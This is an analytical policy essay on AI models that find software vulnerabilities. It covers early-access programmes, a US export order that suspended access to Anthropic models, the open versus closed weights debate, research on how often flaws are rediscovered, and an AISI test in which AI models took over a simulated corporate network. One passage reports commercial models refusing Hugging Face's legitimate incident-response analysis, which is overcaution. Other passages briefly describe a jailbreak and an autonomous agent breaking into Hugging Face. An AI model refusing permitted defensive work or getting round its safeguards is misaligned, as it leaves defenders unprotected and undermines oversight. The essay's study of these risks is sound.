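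A still longer head start would have required Z.ai to wait too. If it had released the weights 60 days after announcing the model on 14 August, instead of two weeks after, they would have come out on about day 189. China's government might have its own reasons to require such a delay, because attackers can also use an open-weight model against Chinese companies, and Chinese defenders could use the time to repair their software. But the delay would help only if other open-weight developers didn't publish a comparable model in the meantime.

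## Who is left without access, and does that weaken defence?

An early-access programme keeps a model from most defenders as well as from attackers. A skilled attacker may be able to steal the model, get around the safeguards on a public version or find a substitute, while a hospital or town council will usually wait until it is offered access. Withholding a model could therefore delay small defenders more than the attackers its developer wants to stop.

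### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey models this objection with three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute if they can't get the AI model. *Opportunistic adversaries* attack mainly when a capable AI model is easy to get. *Distributed defenders* are the many maintainers and organisations not selected for early access.

Defenders and sophisticated adversaries each find an adequate substitute after a random time that averages $1/\lambda$ years. The rate $\lambda$ combines every route to a substitute, including theft, copying the model through its answers, buying access through a middleman and waiting for another developer's release. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17.

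Suppose the developer publishes the model immediately instead. After $t$ years, the expected capability that this has added for group $i$, compared with withholding, is

$$q_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

where $q_i$ is the model's usefulness to the group and $e^{-\lambda_i t}$ is the chance that the group would still be waiting for a substitute. If the model is equally useful to everyone, then after one year publication has added 50% of its full value for defenders and 39% for sophisticated adversaries. This supports the objection. But opportunistic adversaries would hardly ever find a substitute, so they gain nearly 100%. Much then depends on how many of them there are and how much damage they would do.

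Publication can also help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, publication adds 82% for the adversaries and only 22% for defenders, most of whom would have found a substitute anyway.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, early access followed by open release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. Permanently controlled access came out best more often when opportunistic misuse was assumed to be high, in 38% of cases in the top quarter of that range and under 3% in the bottom quarter.

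These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose. When he widened the ranges, controlled access came out best in 32% of cases, almost as many as safeguarded open weights. He also assumes that open release brings larger everyday benefits, such as privacy and competition, which favours openness. None of the four policies quite matches Anthropic's. In Commey's model, early access ends when the weights are published, whereas Anthropic released Fable 5 as a hosted model.

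Commey thinks there isn't enough evidence yet to determine the two rates. AISI's lag of four to seven months is the time between two releases, and a particular group may need more or less time than that before it can use a substitute. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3, so a hospital that can download the model may still be unable to run it. Nobody has measured how long such organisations take to get access to a hosted model, or how often its safeguards block their work.

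Both rates were probably higher in 2026 than in Commey's examples. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was already admitting thousands of defenders by then. Skilled attackers probably still found substitutes faster than hospitals did, because the attackers needed no approval and already had people who could use them.

### Who is left out?

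Lack of permission is only one of the obstacles. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, use the term "trailing-edge" for organisations that have few resources and run old systems. Such organisations face attackers with better tools but can't make much use of AI defences themselves. The obstacles differ between groups:

| Defender | Main obstacle | What access could change |
|---|---|---|
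| Hospital or local government | Few security staff, old equipment | Little, unless somebody can act on the findings |
| Small software vendor | Cost, and proof of competence for the higher tiers | It could search code that nobody else will search |
| Volunteer maintainer | Time to check and repair flaws | More findings, which may make the backlog worse |
| Independent researcher | Anthropic's higher tiers admit only organisations | They could prove that a flaw is exploitable |
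| Company or agency in another country | The developer's rules or the US government's | Much the same as for an American counterpart |

For hospitals and volunteer maintainers, more staff would probably help more than a better model. Restricted access most clearly hurts small vendors and independent researchers, since many of them have the skills to use the model and work on software that large companies ignore. The restriction did help small vendors slightly, because Mosk found that some outside researchers moved from the Glasswing firms' code to other vendors' code.

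Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies fits its worry that a government might compel an organisation to hand over its access. But Chinese companies make phones, routers and cameras used worldwide, and the owners of these devices depend on the manufacturer for patches. The bar probably mattered most between April and late August 2026. After that, Chinese companies could search their code for vulnerabilities with GLM-5.3, although by then attackers could use it too.

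### Why did Fable 5 and Mythos 5 disappear in June?

Defenders who have access can also lose it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order that took effect immediately. It required a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

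The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The company said the method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

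Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports of something more serious, a bypass that exposed the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits. The government published no criteria for its decision, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is more accurate. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem small. But if its description is accurate, its objection is reasonable, because defenders ask models to find and fix flaws every day, and a safeguard that blocked all such requests would block defenders' requests too.

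The shutdown affected ordinary customers of Fable 5 and vetted users of Mythos 5, but it did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that Cisco, a network company, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, had confirmed they still had Mythos Preview. Some companies with access to Anthropic's models also set their own limits. JPMorgan Chase, for example, cut off its staff in Hong Kong, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*.

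Reports conflict on whether ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos before the order. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the agency was about to join Project Glasswing. Outlook Business wrote that the order kept it out, while heise online wrote that it lost access it already had. Either way, ENISA couldn't use the model in the second half of June, when some American companies could.

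DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that even parts of the US National Security Agency lost access that month, apparently because of a separate dispute over Anthropic as a supplier.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, as the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after a 19-day interruption. Most defenders could use Anthropic's other models in the meantime, so the direct damage to their work was probably modest, though the damage to allies' trust may last longer.

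### Can other countries rely on American models?

The order was the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model, according to the legal commentators whom Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Earlier controls covered chip shipments or transfers of model weights. A contract can normally protect a customer against a supplier's failure, but it doesn't help much when the supplier's government orders the supplier to stop.

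European officials were soon negotiating for access with the White House instead of Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported. France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes allies' frustration in July that Washington decided who could use the most capable models. At first, only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could even evaluate Mythos.

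The order shut out Australia's security agencies, among others. In November the American congresswoman Lori Trahan said her government had been wrong to withhold Mythos from partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare this dependence to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though the two had been allies for decades. Building a leading AI model would be harder than building Galileo. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for such models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

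Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries prepare for a loss of access instead of trying to train a rival model. A government could use two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep the weights of an open model on machines it controls. They estimate that the machines would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. The open model would be weaker than the best hosted ones, but much defensive work doesn't need the best model. Their examples of such work include sorting through security logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code.

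This reserve also depends partly on other governments. China could restrict its companies' future open-weight releases, and in July the United States was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights while they can obtain them lawfully.

Allied governments' access had improved a good deal by the autumn. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 in September. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its security models. These arrangements still rely on American companies and, indirectly, on Washington's consent, but they suggest that allied governments are more at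 risk of having their access interrupted than of being shut out for good.

### Can a vendor's patch protect people without the model?

The main reply to the objection is that most people never needed the model themselves, because a vendor's patch protects everyone who installs it.

CERT Polska, Poland's national team for responding to cyberattacks, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the software on MikroTik's network routers. It reported the vulnerabilities to MikroTik, which released fixes, and then confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. One team's access could therefore protect router owners in many countries, if they installed the update.

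The reply is convincing for widely used software whose vendor has access and still issues updates. It is less convincing in three other situations.

A lack of access can directly leave flaws in bespoke systems. Suppose a contractor wrote a town council's system for paying benefits. No other organisation runs that code, so neither Microsoft nor a researcher looking for a widely useful discovery is likely to search it, and the council or its contractor must do it instead. A scanning service built on the withheld model can help, if the council can afford it and somebody can fix the flaws it finds.

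A vendor's patch won't fix a misconfiguration, such as a database left open to the internet or a default password left unchanged. Woodward and Rogoyski note that known AI-assisted attack campaigns have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses like these, along with unpatched systems. An ordinary public model or a simple scanner can find many misconfigurations, so restricted access to Mythos isn't the main reason they persist.

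A hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business will never get a patch, and access to the model wouldn't let the hospital rewrite the scanner's software. The hospital would mostly need money to isolate or replace the machine.

Withholding a model weakens defence most when defenders without access have unusual software and the ability to repair it. Many small vendors and contractors are in this position, as are some maintainers. Far fewer hospitals are, but hospitals suffer when their suppliers lack access.

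### The case for giving everyone the model

Supporters of open access want to end the selection of who gets access. On 24 July 2026 a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation published a statement in favour of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise its security argument: defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation were also founding partners of Project Glasswing, so support for open models doesn't come only from organisations without access.

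More searchers could also find different flaws. In Commey's model, new defenders widen the search because they know other programs, languages and countries. ENISA's experience lends this some support. With help from OpenAI's models, it found four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes.

An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how restrictions on commercial models can hinder defenders. In July an autonomous agent broke into parts of the company's systems, and the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. According to Commey, the team tried leading commercial models first, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the records from outside companies.

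Hugging Face had skilled staff and could pay for hosted models, but the models' safeguards couldn't identify it as the victim. The case doesn't show how often this happens. The company recommended keeping a vetted model in reserve for work that hosted models refuse, but it didn't conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards. Commey suggests that developers could also offer identified responders an emergency mode, with detailed logs and a later review.

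Local use can be cheaper as well. Meta reported that running its largest open-weight Llama 3.1 model cost developers about half as much as using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A small organisation that wants the newest models may not save money, since it would have to buy or rent many processors. In an open letter in July, the Little Tech Association acknowledged on behalf of 179 founders and companies that most users would reach the largest open models through cloud companies. Those companies could log requests and limit misuse, but an attacker with suitable machines could avoid them.

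### The case against open release

Zhang doubts that wider access would favour defenders. Attackers need only one successful exploit, while defenders have to protect everything and can't yet trust AI tools enough to use them fully in the most important systems. He cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

He also stresses that open release is irreversible, while a withheld model can still be released later. The leading closed-model developers didn't sign the July statement when it first appeared. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were raising concerns about Chinese open-weight models with policymakers in Washington that same week.

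Commey points out that safeguards can still stop casual attackers who don't know how to remove them or can't be bothered. This depends on how easy removal is, and GLM-5.3's safeguards are probably too easy to get around to deter anyone with some persistence.

The argument for openness is strongest when attackers can already get the same capability elsewhere. Withholding another model at that level mostly inconveniences defenders, though it also hinders any attackers who can't use the existing one. The argument is much weaker for a model well ahead of anything attackers can use, because opening it would give them a new capability immediately, while defenders would need weeks or months to develop patches with it and get them installed.

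### Do developers profit from scarcity?

Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some warnings about dangerous models also serve as marketing. AI companies need enormous investment, and announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public implies that it is extremely capable. Commey adds that controlled access protects a developer's subscription revenue, user data and customers' dependence on its products, whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. A company that gains from a restriction but doesn't bear the losses from attacks on excluded defenders may keep it in place too long.

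Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked adequate safeguards for a general release. Some of its later decisions fit that explanation. It released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, and it protested when the government made it withdraw the model. It also stores Fable users' data for 30 days to help detect jailbreaks, although it says this carries "real costs for us with customers". Anthropic may still have benefited commercially from the earlier publicity, but a company that wanted to keep access scarce would probably have waited longer before a public release.

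Open release can be profitable too. Commey notes that it can win users for a company's technology and reduce the value of a competitor's product, while the harm from misuse falls on other people. Meta has acknowledged that it benefits when many developers build on Llama, and Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on. We therefore can't judge which policy is safer from commercial motives. A more informative test is whether a developer loosens a restriction once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to many more vetted defenders less than six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, though we can't tell why from the timing alone.

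## Does hardening last once everyone has the same models?

Once attackers have the same models as defenders, the only benefit left from a head start is the repairs defenders made during it. How much those repairs help depends on which flaws attackers can still find. Searching for flaws over the years does seem to make carefully maintained software safer, but so far each much stronger model has found flaws that earlier ones missed.

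### Do flaws run out?

The security researcher Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted as early as 2004 that finding and fixing flaws did much good, because a patch also tells attackers about a flaw they might never have found. Rescorla calls the damage from attacks after publication $C_{pub}$, the damage from secret attacks before publication $C_{priv}$, and the probability that an attacker would have found the flaw anyway $p_r$. Publishing then reduces the expected damage only if

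$$p_r\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub})>C_{pub}$$

If secret attacks do a quarter as much damage as public ones, $p_r$ has to be above 80%. In an online exchange with Rescorla that June, Birger Toedtmann objected that the argument left out automated attacks, which let even a small group do large-scale damage. If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, the threshold falls to 50%. AI agents strengthen this objection because they make it easier for a few people to attack many targets at once.

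The value of $p_r$ depends on how many flaws there are. If flaws are practically endless, an attacker will hardly ever find the same one as a defender. If searching uses them up, people should find fewer new ones as a program ages. Rescorla looked for such a decline in a US government database, using four operating systems with 39 to 111 known flaws each, and found no statistically clear decline. He then pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs in a way that exaggerated any decline. Even so, he estimated that finding half of the flaws took about two and a half years.

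Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology blog, took this to mean that the supply of security bugs was "practically inexhaustible". Its rule of thumb was one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code, so a product with 30 million lines would have about 10,000.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), used more precise data and did find a decline. They traced when each of 140 flaws first appeared in OpenBSD's code, and focused on those already present in the May 1998 version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second. The decline was slow, and slower than Ozment had estimated from less data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Half of the old flaws reported had gone unnoticed for at least 2.6 years.

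*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine. Both became less vulnerable with age, although newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code.

Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were searching, so reports may have fallen partly because fewer people were looking. After a serious flaw called Heartbleed was discovered in the encryption library OpenSSL in 2014, the project became much more active and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, and its code became less complex. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a low number of known flaws may only mean that nobody has searched much.

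The same problem affects today's evidence. Outside researchers filed fewer reports on the Glasswing firms' code. That could mean flaws there are running out, but the researchers had also moved to other vendors' code, and Mosk can't observe how many flaws remain.

The number of flaws left to find also depends on who is searching. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about 68% of the flaws in the 1998 version of OpenBSD, but such an estimate can only cover flaws that the methods of the time could find. Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that had been in the code for most of the period they studied and for two decades afterwards.

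Mozilla argued in 2026 that defenders now have a chance to find every flaw that anyone could find. This is possible only if there is a limit to what better searchers can discover, and Firefox doesn't seem to have reached it yet. Months after Mozilla searched Firefox with Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Cyber still found dozens of serious flaws there. Some may have been in code written after April, but others were probably older flaws that Mythos Preview couldn't find. If so, Mozilla had at most found all the flaws that one model could find.

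### How many of the attacker's flaws have defenders already fixed?

Defenders can remove most flaws and still be easy to attack. Suppose a program has 200 flaws that an attacker could use, and defenders fix 90% of them, which leaves 20. If the attacker finds each remaining flaw with a probability of 10%, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%$$

Rescorla cites the security researcher Anderson, who pointed out that attackers have the advantage when software has many hard-to-find flaws.

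The calculation assumes that which flaws the attacker finds is independent of which ones defenders have found. Of the original 200 flaws, the attacker would find 20 on average, and defenders would have fixed 18 of those. But suppose the attacker's model works much like the defenders' and tends to find the same flaws. If defenders have fixed 99% of what the attacker would find, the attacker has only a 1% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 18%.

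Many attacks also need more than one flaw, such as one in a browser's code engine and another to escape the sandbox. The last column of this table assumes that ten of the remaining flaws are in each part:

| Share of the attacker's finds that defenders have fixed | Chance of success if one flaw is enough | Chance of success if the attack needs one in each part |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 80% |
| 90% | 88% | 42% |
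| 95% | 64% | 16% |
| 99% | 18% | 0.9% |

The same 90% repair rate can therefore leave an attacker almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. The first row describes an attacker whose model is good at finding what the defenders' model misses.

Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose roughly 6% of a secret collection of flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws in browsers and other common software have at least two independent discoverers within a year.

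Even at these low rates, defenders can be well protected if they search much more thoroughly than attackers. In the example with independent searches, the attacker finds only 10% of the flaws that defenders found, but defenders have already fixed 90% of the flaws the attacker finds.

It is unknown what share of the flaws that attackers find with AI models have already been fixed by defenders. When OpenAI searched the Linux kernel in October, other people had apparently already found 38% of the flaws it found. In a post about CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce old flaws, the security company TrendAI reports that different AI systems overlap on less than half of what they solve. TrendAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells its own expertise alongside AI.

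Defenders can increase the overlap between the flaws they find and the flaws attackers find. When a new open-weight model comes out, they can run it on their own code, fix what it finds, and repeat the search with the tools and instructions that attackers are likely to use. This should remove many of the flaws that ordinary criminals would find first, though it won't reveal what a spy agency's private model can find.

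The need to combine several flaws in an attack helps defenders only if each flaw is hard to find. If the attacker in the example had a 50% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the attack would succeed more than 99% of the time, even though it needs a flaw in each part. Models are also getting better at combining the steps of an attack. In one AISI experiment, a model found, for under £150, a way for an ordinary user of a shared computing system to reach other users' data. The attack combined five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. But blocking any one of the five steps would have stopped that particular attack.

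### When does more searching favour defenders?

If attackers and defenders have the same AI model and both keep spending more on searching for software flaws, attackers may gain first and defenders later. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found this pattern in a simple model of attacks on software flaws and called it "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

The 200 flaws can show how this works. Suppose each side independently finds a share $s$ of them, and defenders repair a share $r$ of what they find before attackers can use it. The number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't repaired is then

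$$200\,s\,(1-rs)$$

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders repair everything they find | Usable by attackers if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 90% | 18 | 99 |
| 99% | 2 | 100 |

When both sides find very few of the flaws, more searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders don't know about. Once both find nearly all of them, defenders have already repaired most of what attackers find. Better models start to help defenders when $s$, the share of flaws each side finds, passes $1/(2r)$, where $r$ is the share of found flaws that defenders repair. If defenders repair half of what they find or less, they never pass that point, and better models only make their position worse.

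By November 2026, maintainers were known to have patched only 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. They will probably patch many of the others later, and attackers haven't necessarily found those flaws. But if the share patched stayed that low while attackers obtained equally good models, more searching by both sides would favour attackers. The large companies in Project Glasswing are in a better position because they can fix their own code.

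Defenders also need to search for flaws at least as thoroughly as attackers. That is realistic for Windows or Chrome, whose makers can spend millions of dollars on it, but less so for a town council's benefits system. Hardening also won't last if programmers add new flaws faster than defenders remove old ones.

### What renews the supply?

Repairs to old code last because old code changes slowly. In the final version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter examined, at least 61% of the lines were the same as seven and a half years earlier. If nobody fixed a flaw in such code, it would remain available to attackers for years.

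New code brings new flaws. People reported 6.6 flaws per million lines of OpenBSD code during the study, far fewer than the 333 that Freedom to Tinker's rule of thumb suggests. OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful, but the figure also leaves out flaws nobody had found by 2005.

AI helps programmers write more code. Mosk cites three field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers, in which an AI coding assistant raised the number of tasks completed by about a quarter. If each task introduced as many flaws as before, the number of new flaws would also rise by about a quarter. A check before release that caught one new flaw in five would cancel the increase, since $1.25\times 0.8=1$. Models that can search a whole browser for flaws should be able to catch a larger share than that in newly written code. AI-written code therefore needn't make software less safe, but it probably will where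 nobody runs such checks.

A stronger model can make more flaws exploitable even if nobody writes new code. It may find old flaws that earlier models missed, or combine minor ones that defenders had left unfixed because each seemed harmless. A test by AISI suggests a whole network's defences can become vulnerable to stronger models in the same way.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over Zero Energy, its most secure simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

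Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its business, management and research systems are separate, its administrators use a dedicated machine, and software on the computers looks for signs of an attack. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no planted route for the attacker. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. They had to obtain the stored form of an administrator's password, which would let them control the Windows machines in the research part.

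Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security the typical time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks.

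Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in reality. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Some Windows protections didn't work well in the simulation and were turned off, including Credential Guard, which protects stored login details. The machines lacked the latest patches, and a configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

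The missing security team may be the most important of these. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a team that noticed the attack within five hours could have tried to stop it every time. In Irregular's tests, Astra was no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, which makes it more likely that a good team would notice. But the models worked without human help, and AISI thinks that larger budgets or human guidance could improve their results.

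These conditions make it hard to predict how the models would do against a real company, but they don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the Astra models never failed. The defences that stopped Sol, OpenAI's best model of the summer, no longer worked against its successor.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British companies' networks by themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

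Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level of hacking skill during 2027. In a recent precedent, Kimi K3 completed AISI's easier network, The Last Ones, a few months after Mythos Preview first did. NIST, the US standards agency that runs CAISI, wrote that such successes were no longer limited to a small set of models.

### Does each new model need its own head start?

Defenders probably don't need a head start with a model that is only slightly better than the last, but they would need one after another jump like the one in April. The developer could check whether a head start is needed by running the new model on software that defenders have already searched with the previous one. If it finds a handful of minor flaws in a month, a head start would achieve little. If it finds hundreds of serious ones, attackers will be able to find many of them too once they have a comparable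 model. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October suggests that the second result was still common in 2026. Most of the flaws it found were apparently new, even though several strong models had been available for months.

The result could differ between programs. A browser whose maker constantly searches it for vulnerabilities may need very little extra time, while an industrial control system that nobody has searched before may need a lot. If so, it would make sense to give the makers of neglected software access first, even if they weren't among the first partners last time.

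Later head starts should be easier to organise, because developers have already vetted users and set up ways to report flaws. But unfinished repairs can accumulate. Suppose each new model reveals 100 serious flaws in a program, and its maintainers fix 80 before attackers get a comparable model. Unless the maintainers caught up between models, the 20 left each time would add up to 100 unfixed flaws that attackers could look for after five models.

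Some protections, such as memory-safe languages and isolation, don't depend on finding every flaw before a stronger model does. Neither does removing unused features, which also removes any undiscovered flaws in them. New Zealand's NCSC advised organisations in *Frontier AI* (June 2026) that effective security controls remained their best defence as people continued to find new vulnerabilities.

The British NCSC's advice after Zero Energy includes both lasting measures and recurring work. Organisations need to patch within hours each time somebody finds a serious flaw. Taking a system off the internet protects it from direct online attack, however good the attacker's model is. Passkeys replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, so users have no password to reveal, even if an attacker's message is very persuasive.

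But measures aimed at a whole network can fail, as they did at Zero Energy, which already had separate internal systems and a dedicated machine for administrators. The NCSC therefore also advises organisations to watch continuously for break-ins and practise recovering from them. Based on his data, Rescorla similarly suggested in 2004 moving some effort from finding flaws to faster patching and better recovery. A company with tested backups can restore its files whichever flaw the attacker used, as long as the attacker couldn't reach the backups. Backups don't help with stolen data, though, so a hospital still has to keep attackers away from its patients' records.
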